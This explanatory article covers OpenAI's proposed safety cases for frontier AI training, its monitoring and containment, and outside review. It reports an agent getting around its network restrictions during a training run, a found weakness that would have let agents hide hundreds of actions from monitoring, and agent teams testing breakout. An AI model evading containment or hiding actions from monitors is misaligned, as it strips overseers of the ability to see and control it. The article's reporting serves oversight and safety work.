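By the time a model is ready for release, the developer has already spent most of the money and can earn it back only by selling the model, so it is under less pressure if it has to justify the model earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

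*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, not only to deploy. OpenAI had since learned how much damage a model could do before release. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI's proposed guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, how staff run training, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

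A safety case for training needs different evidence from one for release, because a model that is safe in a sealed environment may not be safe when connected to a customer's systems. During training, developers can't yet test the finished model. OpenAI says that during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of a model's alignment. After release, a model needs access to the outside world to be useful, so alignment and controls on its actions matter more.

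A safety case also has to be right about how people will respond. On September 20, Mint reports, a monitor alerted OpenAI 15 minutes after the agent got around its network restrictions, but staff stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. A safety case that assumed staff would act on the alert immediately would have underestimated how long the agent was outside its restrictions by a factor of about ten. Outside reviewers can find other false assumptions. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

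OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. It was still working on the framework on September 28, three days before it resumed training its most advanced models, after cutting off their internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out. In November it said it had introduced safety cases and that every model now needed a safety review before internal use and again before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. This is more scrutiny than a single check before launch, but the reviewers belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.
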